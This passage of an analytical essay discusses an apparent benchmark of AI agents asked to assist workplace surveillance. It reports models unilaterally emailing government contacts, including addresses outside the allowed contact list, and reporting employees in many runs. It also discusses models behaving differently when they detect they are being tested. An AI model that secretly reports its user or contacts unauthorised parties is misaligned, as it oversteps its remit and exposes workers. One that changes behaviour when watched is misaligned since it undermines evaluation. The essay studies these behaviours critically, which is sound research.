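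The error could also go the other way. A model that detects a test of whistleblowing may send a dramatic email that it wouldn't send in a real office. SurveilBench checked its documents for realism and removed file names that could reveal the test, but a language model wrote every document. GLM 5.1 contacted the government in 20% of runs with the invented public-risk scenarios and in none of the runs with the real Enron emails. Detecting the test could explain part of that difference, but the contents of the emails could explain it just as well.

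Testers could write two versions of each scenario, one obviously artificial and one as realistic as possible. If the model helps much more often in the realistic version, its ordinary test scores understate how readily it would help with real surveillance. A developer could also weaken the model's internal signal that it is being tested and see whether its behavior changes. Neither method would be conclusive, since a model might recognize both versions as tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

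### Should an agent refuse, tell the user or report?

In SurveilBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reported the employer for monitoring its workers, including to a government contact in 36% of the personal-risk runs. One of its emails had the subject "referral: potential surveillance of protected labor activity", and it sent some emails to addresses that weren't on the contact list. Three other models also reported employers, but much less often.

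There is a good argument for letting an agent expose secret surveillance. Workers rarely discover it, and the US labor board can't act until someone files a charge. People who expose it can be blacklisted, as Alan Wainwright was in Britain. An agent that carries out the surveillance has seen the evidence, and an employer can't blacklist the agent.

But Gemini 3.1 Pro also reported employees to the government in 61% of the same set of runs, so it did not reliably protect their privacy. An agent that reports an employer can also expose workers, because an email about illegal monitoring of a union meeting may include attendees' names. The agent also can't interview anyone or find out whether the company is conducting a lawful investigation.

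Even a much better agent would raise many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 employers used an assistant for illegal surveillance, and the agent reported 90% of those employers and 5% of the others, only about 15% of its reports would be correct. A regulator without enough staff for its current cases might soon ignore all the agent's reports.

Refusing does less damage when the agent is wrong, because an employer with a legitimate reason to forward a message can have a person do it. But a silent refusal leaves the worker unaware of what the employer tried to do, and the employer can switch to another model.

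Telling the user would give workers the information they need to protect themselves or file a charge. The main objection, that it could warn a thief about an investigation, is weaker than it looks because an employer doesn't have to investigate a suspect through the suspect's own assistant. Its security staff can use a separate tool and keep a record of why they searched.

By default, an assistant should probably refuse to report secretly on its user, and should answer truthfully if the user asks whether it has contacted anyone. If it finds a leaked access key or a safety problem, it can put that in the summary the user asked for. A company that wants automatic security alerts can announce them in advance, and the assistant can tell the user whenever it sends one. Reports to outside authorities are better left to people until tests show that agents can tell illegal surveillance from an ordinary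 investigation with far fewer mistakes than in this example.
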